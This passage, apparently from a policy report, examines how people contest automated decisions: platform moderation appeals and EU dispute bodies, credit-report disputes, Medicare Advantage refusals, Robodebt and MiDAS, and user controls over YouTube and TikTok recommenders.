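Suppose each group made 1,000 appeals and moderators granted 100 from each. If moderators read all 1,000 appeals in the control group but only 300 in the other, the success rate among the appeals they read would be 10% in the control group and 33% in the other, although the same number of people would have won.

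The totals could have come out equal even if some deserving users abandoned their appeals, because others may have won by giving moderators better information. The trial also concerned bans, where moderators wanted to see whether someone had reflected on their behaviour. The nurse did nothing wrong, so questions about her remorse would only insult her.

Friction is easier to justify when it produces information that the reviewer needs. The AppealMod questions covered facts that moderators would otherwise have had to find themselves. The many clicks in Meta's reporting process put people off without producing such information. A platform could test its own form as Atreja and colleagues did, and also estimate how many of the people who gave up had a good case by contacting a sample of them.

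### Extra review for some accounts

Under its *cross-check* programme, Meta can send a post from a selected account to additional human reviewers when its normal process finds that the post breaks a rule, and leave the post up while they decide. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the programme had included at least 5.8 million users in 2020. It also described a 2019 case in which moderators could not promptly delete intimate images of a woman that a famous footballer had posted without her consent, so tens of millions of people saw them.

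Some posts can reasonably get more review than others, because mistakes about them would do more harm. If Facebook wrongly removes a news agency's report during an election, far more people lose information than if it wrongly removes a holiday photo. But fame or commercial value is a poor guide to that harm, so the nurse's photo may deserve more review than a celebrity's advertisement.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, published an opinion on cross-check in December 2022. It concluded that Meta had designed the programme more around business concerns than human rights. Reviews took more than five days on average, and posts that broke the rules stayed up during that time, when they would normally get most of their views.

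The board recommended that Meta prioritize accounts important for human rights, such as those of journalists, and hide posts that appeared to be serious violations until reviewers had checked them. Meta accepted most of the 32 recommendations at least in part. It refused to mark the accounts of celebrities and business partners publicly, so ordinary users still can't tell which of these accounts get the extra review.

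### Taking a dispute to an independent body

If Instagram rejects the nurse's complaint, Article 21 lets her take it to a certified dispute settlement body. The European Commission lists nine, and she can choose any that covers her platform, language and type of dispute, even one in another country. The service is usually free or cheap for users, and the platform pays all the fees if the user wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases.

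A body that earns fees from disputes needs users to choose it, which could tempt it to favour them. The DSA addresses part of this risk by requiring that the pay of the people who decide cases not depend on the outcome. National regulators can also withdraw a body's certification.

The fullest recent figures come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre, based in Ireland, received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were within its remit and contained enough information. It asks the platform for the post and then judges whether the platform followed its own rules. When it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

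That average combines very different disputes:

| What the user challenged | Decisions after seeing the content | Share in which the centre disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|---|
| A decision to leave a post up | About 2,160 | 63% |
| The removal of a post | About 590 | 52% |
| The suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Nearly three-quarters of the reviewed disputes came from people or groups who wanted a platform to take something down. The figure closest to the nurse's situation is the 52% for removed posts, or the 48% for posts removed under adult nudity rules.

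The results also differ by platform:

| Platform | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave a post up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 55% of 341 | 55% of 599 |
| Instagram | 47% of 167 | 71% of 770 |
| TikTok | 49% of 83 | 63% of 564 |
| YouTube | No figure | 53% of 227 |

The differences in the first column are small enough to be due to chance. Those in the second are larger but partly reflect who complained. Three organisations that monitor hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts left up, and they presumably chose posts they considered clear violations. We therefore can't conclude from Instagram's 71% that it moderates worse than YouTube.

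Organisations can find patterns that individual users would miss. digiQ, a Slovak group, won 84% of its reviewed disputes. Most of them concerned hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. This suggests a weakness in moderating a smaller language, which a platform can correct for everyone who uses that language.

### Winning because the platform sent nothing

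The centre decided 7,378 disputes, 72% of the total, without seeing the content. These were "default decisions", which it may make in the user's favour if a platform doesn't send a post within 30 days. If the post is still online, the centre can follow the link and judge it directly.

If default decisions counted as ordinary wins, users would have won 88% of their cases, but that number would mostly measure how often platforms failed to cooperate. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases, but in only 72.1% of those where it reviewed the substance. Those figures come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights and the others for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice.

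Suspended accounts are the worst affected. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them. Over 4,600 of these concerned Facebook and Instagram, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of those Facebook and Instagram disputes. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the post that led to the suspension, or send the user's profile text, which is of little use. The centre also reports that some platforms wrongly claim suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21.

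A default decision may be worth little to someone who has lost an account. She has officially won, but nobody has examined whether the suspension was right, and the platform doesn't have to lift it. The centre hears every week from users frustrated by this. Platforms, dispute bodies and regulators are working on common standards for sharing the material.

Platforms sometimes fail to cooperate with dispute bodies without intending to. Eder and colleagues note that some have trouble tracing a moderation decision through their own systems, and an Austrian dispute body blamed a complicated registration process for hindering cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. But a platform that can't retrieve the post that led to a suspension also can't properly review an internal complaint about that suspension.

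### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

Because the rulings aren't binding, a user who wins still depends on the platform to act. User Rights found that cases ended as it recommended nearly 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% of the time at Meta.

This measure also counts cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. A stricter measure is how often complainants got what they wanted, either because the platform conceded before a ruling or because it followed a ruling in their favor. This happened in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. These rates vary much more between platforms than the overturn rates do, so a user's chance of getting a post back may depend more on the company than on the strength of her case.

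Appeals Centre Europe can't calculate a comparable rate because platforms don't consistently tell it what they did after its decisions. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three hate speech organisations, but knows of only a handful that they carried out. After a Champions League match in March 2026, it ruled against Meta in all 20 disputes it reviewed about racist comments, but several of the comments stayed up.

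Some disputes succeed. In December 2025, a Czech photographer submitted a dispute after Facebook removed an artistic nude photo, even though the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. That wait may be acceptable for a portfolio but not for a screening campaign. The centre takes 65 days on average.

Thomas Hughes, who runs the centre, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that rulings have value even when platforms don't have to follow them, because they reveal recurring faults and push platforms to reconsider. The DSA also requires the largest platforms to reduce the systemic risks they create, and lists carrying out dispute bodies' decisions as one way to do so. A regulator could therefore use a long record of ignored rulings as evidence against a platform. This may eventually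 improve moderation, but it doesn't restore individual posts such as the nurse's photo.

Early settlement seems more promising for the user. User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start and invites it to reconsider. Platforms corrected the decision at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, with a rate of more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Where platforms take part, this saves both sides a full review, but platforms could presumably have made many of these corrections earlier if they had considered the same explanation in the internal appeal.

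### How the Oversight Board differs

Meta's Oversight Board has more power over a single post than the EU's dispute bodies, but it hears very few cases. Since late 2020, users anywhere have been able to ask the board to review a decision after they finish Meta's own appeal process, and Meta can also refer cases. Meta funds the board through an independent trust, which also provided the grant to set up Appeals Centre Europe. Hughes was the board's founding director.

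The board chooses cases that are difficult or could affect many users. In 2022 people submitted about 1.3 million appeals, and the board published roughly a dozen full decisions. It has since added shorter procedures, but the nurse's chance of a hearing is still close to zero.

| | Internal complaint | EU dispute settlement body | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The platform | A certified independent body | Outside experts whom a Meta-funded trust pays |
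| Scale | 165 million contested decisions in two years | More than 10,000 decisions in a year at the largest reporting body named here | Very few of the appeals it receives |
| Time limit | None in days | 90 days, or up to 180 | Normally 90 days |
| Effect on the post | The platform corrects its own decision | A recommendation | Binding on Meta unless compliance would break the law |
| Effect on the rules | Depends on the platform | None directly, but rulings can reveal patterns | Recommendations that Meta must answer |

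One of the board's first decisions concerned a post much like the nurse's. In October 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's pictures showing symptoms of breast cancer, although the rules allowed them. After the board selected the case, Meta restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The board ruled anyway, in January 2021, because the same thing could happen to other people. It recommended that Meta tell users when software has removed a post and let them appeal to a person in some of those cases.

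Selection by the board can be enough to make Meta change a decision. Meta concluded that its original decision had been wrong in nearly two-thirds of the cases the board shortlisted in 2022. Because the board looks for doubtful cases, this figure is a poor guide to how often Meta's ordinary decisions are wrong, but it suggests that Meta's normal appeals miss errors that its staff can see when they look carefully.

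### Correcting the classifier as well as the post

A platform can keep repeating a mistake even after granting appeals against it. In 2022 the Oversight Board ruled on a cartoon that criticised police violence in Colombia. A moderator's mistake had put the cartoon in a bank of forbidden images, and Meta's software automatically removed matching copies. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won. But Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the board, which meant its software could still remove new copies.

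Meta had most of a working appeals process in that case. Users could challenge the removals, and reviewers recognised the error and restored the posts. But Meta had not connected successful appeals to the image bank. The board recommended that Meta review whether an image belonged in the bank once the rate of successful appeals against its removal passed a set threshold.

Fixing a classifier is less direct because no single entry causes the error. If reviewers restore many breast examination photos, engineers can add those photos to the training data with the correct label, or the platform can have a person review similar images before removing them. Moving the cutoff would also save some of these photos, but it would let through more pornography with similar scores.

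Successful appeals give engineers a biased sample of moderation errors, because they come only from people who knew how to appeal and thought it worthwhile. If nurses appeal and teenagers don't, retraining on appeals alone will mostly correct the errors that affect nurses. A platform can reduce this bias by adding a random sample of uncontested removals to the training data. It should add rejected appeals only after a second reviewer has checked them, or the classifier will learn the first reviewer's mistakes.

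Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use dispute bodies' reasoning to adjust automated thresholds, clarify rules and train moderators. When a platform withholds content from a dispute body, the resulting default decision can't be used this way because it contains no judgement about the post. The platform therefore loses an outside check on its classifiers and leaves the user without a proper review.

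## Letting people contest credit, insurance and benefit decisions

Being refused a loan, hospital stay or benefit payment can harm someone far more than having a photo removed. The organisation that makes the decision has often relied on another organisation's data, so the person may have to persuade both.

### The notice after a refused loan

In the earlier loan example, software rejected an applicant with a score of 655 because her bank had never reported her credit limit. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to notify her of the decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, writes the detailed rule.

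Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender that rejects an applicant must either give her its principal reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. Writing that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. One accepted way to find the reasons is to compare her points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. If she got 30 points for credit use where they averaged 75, and 40 points for time in her job where they averaged 45, credit use is the main reason.

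The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her. It can write "use of available credit" and leave out the 80% figure that would reveal the mistake. The EU's Court of Justice expects a fuller explanation. Under a second US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relies on a credit report must tell her so, and she can then get a free copy from the credit bureau and look for the missing limit.

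Neither law gives her a right to a human decision. The lender can send an accurate notice and close the file. If she gets her credit report corrected, she will usually have to apply again.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including two on refusal notices, one of which covered decisions based on complex algorithms, and another on how to investigate disputes (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawals left the statutes, regulations and official interpretations unchanged, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a legal advocacy group (NCLC (2025)). The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires a lender to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. Applicants therefore keep the right to specific reasons, but lenders have lost some of the regulator's advice on how to give those reasons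 when they use complex models.

### How a dispute becomes a code

If the applicant disputes the missing limit, the bureau has 30 days to investigate, plus another 15 if she sends new evidence after filing, according to American Banker. If the bureau doesn't resolve the dispute in time, it has to drop the item.

Equifax, one of the three nationwide US credit bureaus, processes about 765,000 disputes a month. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) sets out how most disputes about loans and cards passed through its systems:

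1. A person who disputed an item online chose from a short list of ready-made descriptions, which covered less than a quarter of Equifax's internal codes.
2. Equifax sent the lender a form with one or two numeric codes, any short text in the description field, and any documents the person had supplied.
3. The lender replied with a two-digit code meaning that the item was accurate or that Equifax should change or delete it.
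4. Equifax followed the reply, in the vast majority of cases without reviewing it.

This process could easily fail the applicant. Her bank never reported a limit, so her report, which shows none, matches what the bank submitted. If the bank's software only compares the two, it will find no difference and send back the code for "accurate".

A card statement might not have helped her. Equifax rejected some reliable documents because they showed only part of an account number, and it didn't publish its criteria. Its staff never looked at most of the documents people sent online. If someone submitted more than two disputes about the same item within 90 days, Equifax presumed that the later ones were frivolous unless they contained new information. This rule could block people whose first dispute Equifax had handled badly.

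Equifax neither admitted nor denied these findings. The order required it to reform its process and pay a $15 million penalty, according to the CFPB.

The credit score of Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, fell by about 85 points because all three credit bureaus listed her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan as hers. She sent documents, and the loan's account manager confirmed that she didn't owe the money, but the bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. She sued them in January 2026, according to ProPublica.

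ProPublica reports that the credit bureau TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items in 2021. If they had examined every item themselves, they would have had about 32 seconds for each, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. TransUnion says it has since hired more staff but won't say how many.

### Complaining to the regulator

People who can't resolve a dispute with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and requires a response. The CFPB received 5.8 million complaints about credit reporting in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). In 88% of the complaints that companies answered, the person reported having first tried to resolve the problem with the company. Companies closed 40% with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected report, and 51% with only an explanation.

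The share of complaints resolved in the consumer's favour varies widely between the three big credit bureaus. Experian's fell from nearly 20% in 2024 to less than 1% in 2025, according to ProPublica's analysis. TransUnion's had roughly halved by October 2025, while Equifax, which had just come under a consent order, showed no similar decline. ProPublica links the declines to the Trump administration's cuts at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The credit bureaus blame a flood of illegitimate complaints, many from companies that charge people to challenge accurate debts.

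The CFPB's account is more positive. It reports that the three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Both accounts can be true, because the number of complaints roughly doubled. The CFPB also found that companies had defined relief differently, so comparisons between bureaus are unreliable. Those differences wouldn't explain a sudden fall at one bureau unless it changed its own definition.

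In 2026 the CFPB began telling people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the CFPB. They must confirm that they did so more than 45 days ago and that the dispute is no longer pending, according to Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. Chi Chi Wu of the NCLC objects that the law creating the CFPB contains no such condition (NCLC (2026)).

The condition may keep out some abusive complaints, but it could also hinder honest ones, because bureaus and consumers disagree about who has already filed a dispute. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of consumers said they had already filed one, but Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. By mid-2025, all three bureaus were taking more than 50 days on average to answer a complaint. Adding the 45-day wait brings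 the total to over three months, which is too long for many people trying to buy a home.

### Correcting data and contesting a score

A successful dispute corrects the data in someone's file but doesn't let them challenge how the model weighs those data or where the lender sets its cutoff.

| What the person thinks is wrong | Example | What they can do in the US | What they can do in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
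| The data | A missing credit limit | Dispute it with the bureau or the lender | Ask the bureau or the lender to correct it |
| The score | The model gives a short credit history too much weight | Challenge unlawful discrimination, but no general right to a review | Contest an automated decision that relies on the score |
| The cutoff | The lender refuses everyone below 660 | Ask for an exception, which the lender need not consider | Ask for a human review, which may uphold the refusal |

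A score can be wrong even when the data behind it are correct. Equifax sold lenders inaccurate credit scores after test code got into a live scoring system. Someone affected could have checked every entry in her file without finding a mistake.

Applicants in the US have also lost one way to challenge a model or a cutoff. Under the old Regulation B, the CFPB's rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender could be liable for "disparate impact", a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. An amendment that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed this liability, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but applicants will find it much harder to prove that anyone intended a scoring model to discriminate.

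Fair housing groups and two companies challenged the amendment in May 2026, and written arguments in that case run until January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed a second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The amended rule was still in force in early November (Legal 500, *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments*, 2026).

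### What Germans can check in their SCHUFA score

SCHUFA, the German credit bureau in the Court of Justice case, introduced a simpler score on 17 March 2026. Huertas writes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the score uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 data points, and that people can add up their own points. The criteria include missed payments, the age of the oldest credit card and the number of recent credit enquiries. A free online account shows people their data and the same score that companies see.

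The maximum score is 999 points. Someone with no recorded payment problem gets 264 points for that criterion. After a problem is resolved, the person gets 100 points at first, 135 after one year and 152 after two. Suppose a man finds a payment problem in his file, listed as resolved a year ago. He knows that it lowers his score by 129 points. If the entry is false, having it removed would restore those points. Otherwise, waiting another year would add 17.

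Errors are much easier to find this way than from a US notice that mentions only "payment history". But he can't tell from the points whether a lender will accept him, because each lender chooses its own cutoff and can use other information, such as his income. SCHUFA updates the data and scores only at the start of each quarter, so a correction may take weeks to reach his score.

The score in an applicant's SCHUFA account may not be the one a lender used. By March 2026, only about a quarter of the companies that used SCHUFA's industry scores had switched to the new score, and the old ones remain available until the end of 2028. A refused applicant should ask which score the lender used.

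A simple score could predict less well, leading to more mistaken refusals and bad loans. SCHUFA says its customers' tests confirmed the new score's accuracy. It also reports that 83% of people stayed in the same score class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down, but those figures don't measure how well the score predicts.

If the man's data are correct and he still disagrees with an automated refusal, he can ask the lender for human intervention. According to Huertas, the lender must be able to show that it carried out a genuine, individual review. The reviewer could consider a new job that SCHUFA has no record of, but can still refuse him.

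### Few Medicare Advantage patients appeal, and most of them win

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Nearly all members must get the insurer's approval before treatment, known as prior authorisation, for some expensive services. The health policy organisation KFF published the newest figures in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of official data.

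Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals they reconsidered. That is about 380,000 reversals, while about 3.6 million refusals were not appealed.

Like any overturn rate, the 80.7% isn't an error rate. KFF notes that some requests may have lacked the right paperwork at first.

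A random sample is a better guide to the error rate. In a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department examined prior authorisation requests refused during one week in June 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That is much lower than the reversal rate, but at 2024 volumes it would still mean hundreds of thousands of wrong refusals a year.

Appeal rates and outcomes varied widely between insurers. Members of Kaiser plans appealed 1.6% of refusals and won 51.0% of those appeals, while CVS members appealed 19.9% of refusals. Centene's reviewers reversed 95.5% of appealed refusals. The figures don't separate types of treatment, so they can't show how much of this variation comes from the appeal process. They also don't show which refusals involved an algorithm.

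### What the lawsuits over algorithmic refusals have established

In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. They alleged that it used a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, to override doctors and cut off nursing home coverage. They also alleged that the company knew more than 90% of the tool's refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps plan patients' care and does not make coverage decisions. Humana faces a similar lawsuit.

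In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let two continue, both about whether the company broke its contracts with patients. The company had promised in these contracts that doctors and other clinical staff would make coverage decisions. The judge did not decide whether the families' allegations were true.

The 90% figure comes from refusals that patients appealed, so it has the same weakness as the 80.7%. The evidence that refusals increased is firmer. In October 2024 a US Senate investigations subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The report also shows that the company automated more of the process in that period, but this doesn't prove that nH Predict caused the increase or that the extra refusals were wrong.

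### How Robodebt made people disprove their debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. The agency had used these records before, but its staff normally investigated discrepancies and could ask the person's employer for payslips. From 2016, the people suspected of owing money had to do that work themselves.

The scheme's main fault was that it spread annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The software divides the A$13,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to owe A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600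 in total.

The scheme then shifted the burden of proof in three steps:

1. The agency sent her a letter asking her to confirm or correct her income, sometimes years after she had earned it.
2. If she didn't reply or couldn't find her payslips, the software used the average.
3. The agency treated the result as a debt and could take the money from her benefits or tax refund.

The law required the government to show that she owed the money, which an average couldn't do, but in practice she had to prove that she didn't owe it. Some people never saw the letter because they had moved, and others paid because they assumed the government's figures were right.

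Appeals did help some individuals. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's administrative appeals tribunal, ruled that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt, and he ruled the same way in later cases. The government accepted these rulings without appealing but kept using averaging for everyone else. An appeal would have led to a published ruling at a higher level. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at Carney's level, so other people couldn't easily learn about the winning argument.

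Court cases could also end without a ruling. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government cancelled the debt before the judge could decide whether the method was lawful. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented Masterton, brought another case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone and, days later, conceded in court that Amato's debt was invalid.

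A class action followed, and in 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. By then the government had agreed to cancel the debts and refund the money. People didn't have to win individual appeals to get a refund, so many who had never complained got their money back.

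### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' records with employers' records to find conflicts, and sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt later did with annual income. Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS also treated discrepancies as possible fraud.

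The system sent claimants a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information, often through an online account they had stopped checking after finding work. If they didn't reply within about ten days, or chose an answer that the software counted against them, it could find them guilty of fraud without any employee reviewing the case. Besides repaying the money, they faced a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, plus interest. Someone accused of taking $1,000 could therefore owe $5,000 before interest.

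Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but the agency failed to tell many of them about the finding. They learned of it only when the state took their wages or tax refund, long after the deadline. Those who did receive a notice often couldn't tell which fact they had to disprove.

Claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year. It then reviewed all 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone and found that 93% were wrong.

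In 2017 the agency settled the federal case and agreed to further reviews. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could also seek compensation for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

Both systems treated missing evidence as evidence against the person. An agency can avoid this by requiring its staff to obtain wage records for the relevant weeks before claiming a debt, and to find evidence of intent before alleging fraud. If a claimant doesn't reply, the agency should try to reach them another way.

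### Who appeals, and how to help more people do so

People are more likely to appeal if they learn about the decision in time, understand the reason, have the documents and expect somebody to listen. Illness, a change of address or poor English can prevent an appeal. A person who can't pay for treatment or rent may have to accept a partial offer. Sheppard sorts out other people's finances for a living, and she found that even knowledge isn't always enough.

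A plain notice is the cheapest improvement. A Robodebt letter could have shown the calculation: "We assumed that you earned A$500 in every fortnight." A student whose earnings varied would have seen the mistake immediately. The notice should also state the deadline, list the documents that would help and name somebody to call.

Help from an adviser can add to the effect of a notice. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) tested both in a randomised trial with about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for food assistance but didn't receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those who got no contact enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received information and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application. The gains may be different for appeals, but many of the obstacles are similar.

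In health insurance, the doctor's office often contests the decision for the patient, since it has the medical records and knows the rules. Advisers can also notice when several clients have the same problem. Masterton and Amato each disputed only one debt, but Victoria Legal Aid could see that the method behind both was unlawful.

People can better afford to wait for the result of an appeal if their payments continue in the meantime. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off someone's welfare. Recipients of Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, can usually keep their payments during a first appeal if they ask within 10 days of receiving a notice that the government will reduce or stop their payments. The short deadline makes a clear notice essential. The government may ask for the money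 back if recipients lose, which could discourage people who are unsure of their case.

The equivalent for a disputed debt is to pause collection. This also gives the agency a reason to decide quickly, because it has to wait for the money. People applying for a new loan or a treatment they haven't started are harder to protect this way, so they need a fast decision instead.

An organisation can also review decisions without waiting for people to ask. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. This spares the patient from having to appeal again, but it doesn't help people who never appeal.

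Reviewing similar cases after a successful appeal also helps people who don't appeal. Suppose the same fault causes 1,000 wrong refusals and people appeal at the Medicare Advantage rate of 11.5%. Even if every appeal succeeds, 885 people still have a wrong decision. An agency that looks for the fault after the first few successful appeals can correct all 1,000. It should search for cases that went through the same faulty step, such as income averaging, rather than cases with similar debts, which may have different causes.

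This works only if staff record why an appeal succeeded and someone has the authority to reopen other cases. The agency should correct decisions automatically when the change helps the person. It should give people notice and a chance to respond before making them worse off, because the review could otherwise repeat the mistake it was meant to fix.

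## Letting users and staff change what a recommender shows

A refused loan or benefit is a decision with a date and a reason, so the applicant has something to appeal. A feed seldom gives its users such a decision. Someone who has given up gambling but keeps seeing betting videos may have no complaint about any single video. A baker who posts a video that ranks too low for anyone to see usually has nothing to appeal either.

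Platforms therefore give viewers controls instead of appeals. These controls do little for the baker, who won't find out if a viewer blocks her channel. Only the platform's staff can change a ranking for everyone, and they often do so without telling viewers or authors.

### How a control changes the ranking

Suppose a feed ranker scores each video for a viewer with this formula:

score = P(watches to the end) + 2 × P(likes) − 10 × P(hides)

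For a betting video, the ranker predicts a 50% chance that the viewer will watch to the end, a 10% chance that she will like it and a 2% chance that she will hide it. The score is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.50. A baking video with chances of 30%, 10% and 0.5% scores 0.45, so the betting video comes first.

She presses "not interested" on several betting videos, and the ranker raises its estimate that she will hide the next one from 2% to 5%. This lowers the betting video's score to 0.20, well below the baking video's. But if she then watches a few betting videos to the end on a bad evening, the first prediction may rise to 80%. That would return the score to 0.50 and put the betting video back on top, even though she never withdrew her objection.

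The effect of a "see less" button depends on the weight designers give it. When Twitter published parts of its ranking code in 2023, a predicted like had a weight of 0.5, and a predicted negative reaction, such as asking to see less of something, had a weight of −74. Raising the predicted chance of a negative reaction by one percentage point therefore lowered a post's score by more than a guaranteed like raised it.

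Other controls act at different points:

| Control | What it changes | How unwanted posts can return |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | Lowers the predicted appeal of similar posts | The viewer watches similar posts again |
| Blocking a channel | Removes its posts before scoring | Other channels post the same kind of thing |
| Topic or keyword filter | Removes or lowers posts that software assigns to the topic | The software fails to recognise the topic |
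| Reset | Deletes the history behind the predictions | The ranker learns the same habits again |
| Non-personalised feed | Replaces the objective, for example with newest first | Accounts she follows post it, or it is popular with everyone |

A viewer who has stopped gambling needs a filter that removes betting videos, but many platforms offer only a button that makes them less likely to appear. YouTube said in a statement quoted by 9to5Google that its controls deliberately don't filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. That worry is reasonable for political news, but it is a poor reason to keep showing betting videos to someone who has asked not to see them.

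### Testing YouTube's buttons

The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for a more open internet, ran the largest independent test of such controls. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla randomly assigned what the button did, as its *Quantitative study* describes. For some people it sent YouTube a dislike, for others it sent "not interested" or "don't recommend channel", and for others it removed the video from their watch history. In a control group the button did nothing, and another group had no added button.

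The study ran from December 2021 to June 2022 with 22,722 participants, and 6,147 of them rejected at least one video. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended to the same person afterwards, and counted a pair as a "bad recommendation" if the two were too similar. Research assistants judged 44,434 of the 163 million pairs, and a model trained to recognise similar videos classified the rest.

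Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations compared with doing nothing. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, a dislike 12% and "not interested" 11%. According to Tubefilter (2022), 39% of pairs in the control group were bad recommendations, compared with 22% for people whose button sent "don't recommend channel".

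Random assignment makes the comparison between buttons convincing, but Mozilla applied a strict standard, counting any similar recommendation after a rejection as bad even if the person had gone on to watch more videos of that kind. Mozilla acknowledges this but argues that the buttons should still work because YouTube offers viewers no other way to refuse a recommendation.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result for the same "not interested" button. Each of their automated accounts watched 40 videos on one topic, such as atheism or right-wing politics, and then tried one method of removing that topic from its recommendations. Pressing "not interested" removed 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage on average, more than any other method. None of the methods made much difference to the recommendations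 beside a video that was playing.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The automated accounts pressed the button every time the topic appeared, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they felt like it and otherwise used YouTube as usual. Mozilla also counted recommendations beside videos, where Liu and colleagues found almost no effect. The button can apparently clear a topic from the homepage of someone who presses it consistently, but few people do.

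Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44% had never heard of the "not interested" button. Those who used it rated it 3.42 out of 5, lower than "don't recommend channel", which had worked less well in the experiment.

### How quickly TikTok forgets a rejection

TikTok relies more on what people watch than on whom they follow, so a viewer can't fix her feed by unfollowing accounts. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's controls on automated accounts that simulated an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They copied each account's viewing history onto new accounts, so that accounts with identical histories could then behave differently.

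In an initial test, cooking videos filled 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was close to the level for an account with no history. In ten of 15 further experiments, "Not Interested" worked significantly better than skipping.

Some of the accounts then started watching the topic again. Among accounts that had skipped it for 200 videos, the topic came back in 11 of the 15 experiments, meaning that these accounts saw significantly more of it than identical accounts that kept skipping. Topics came back less often after "Not Interested", but each one, including betting, came back at least once.

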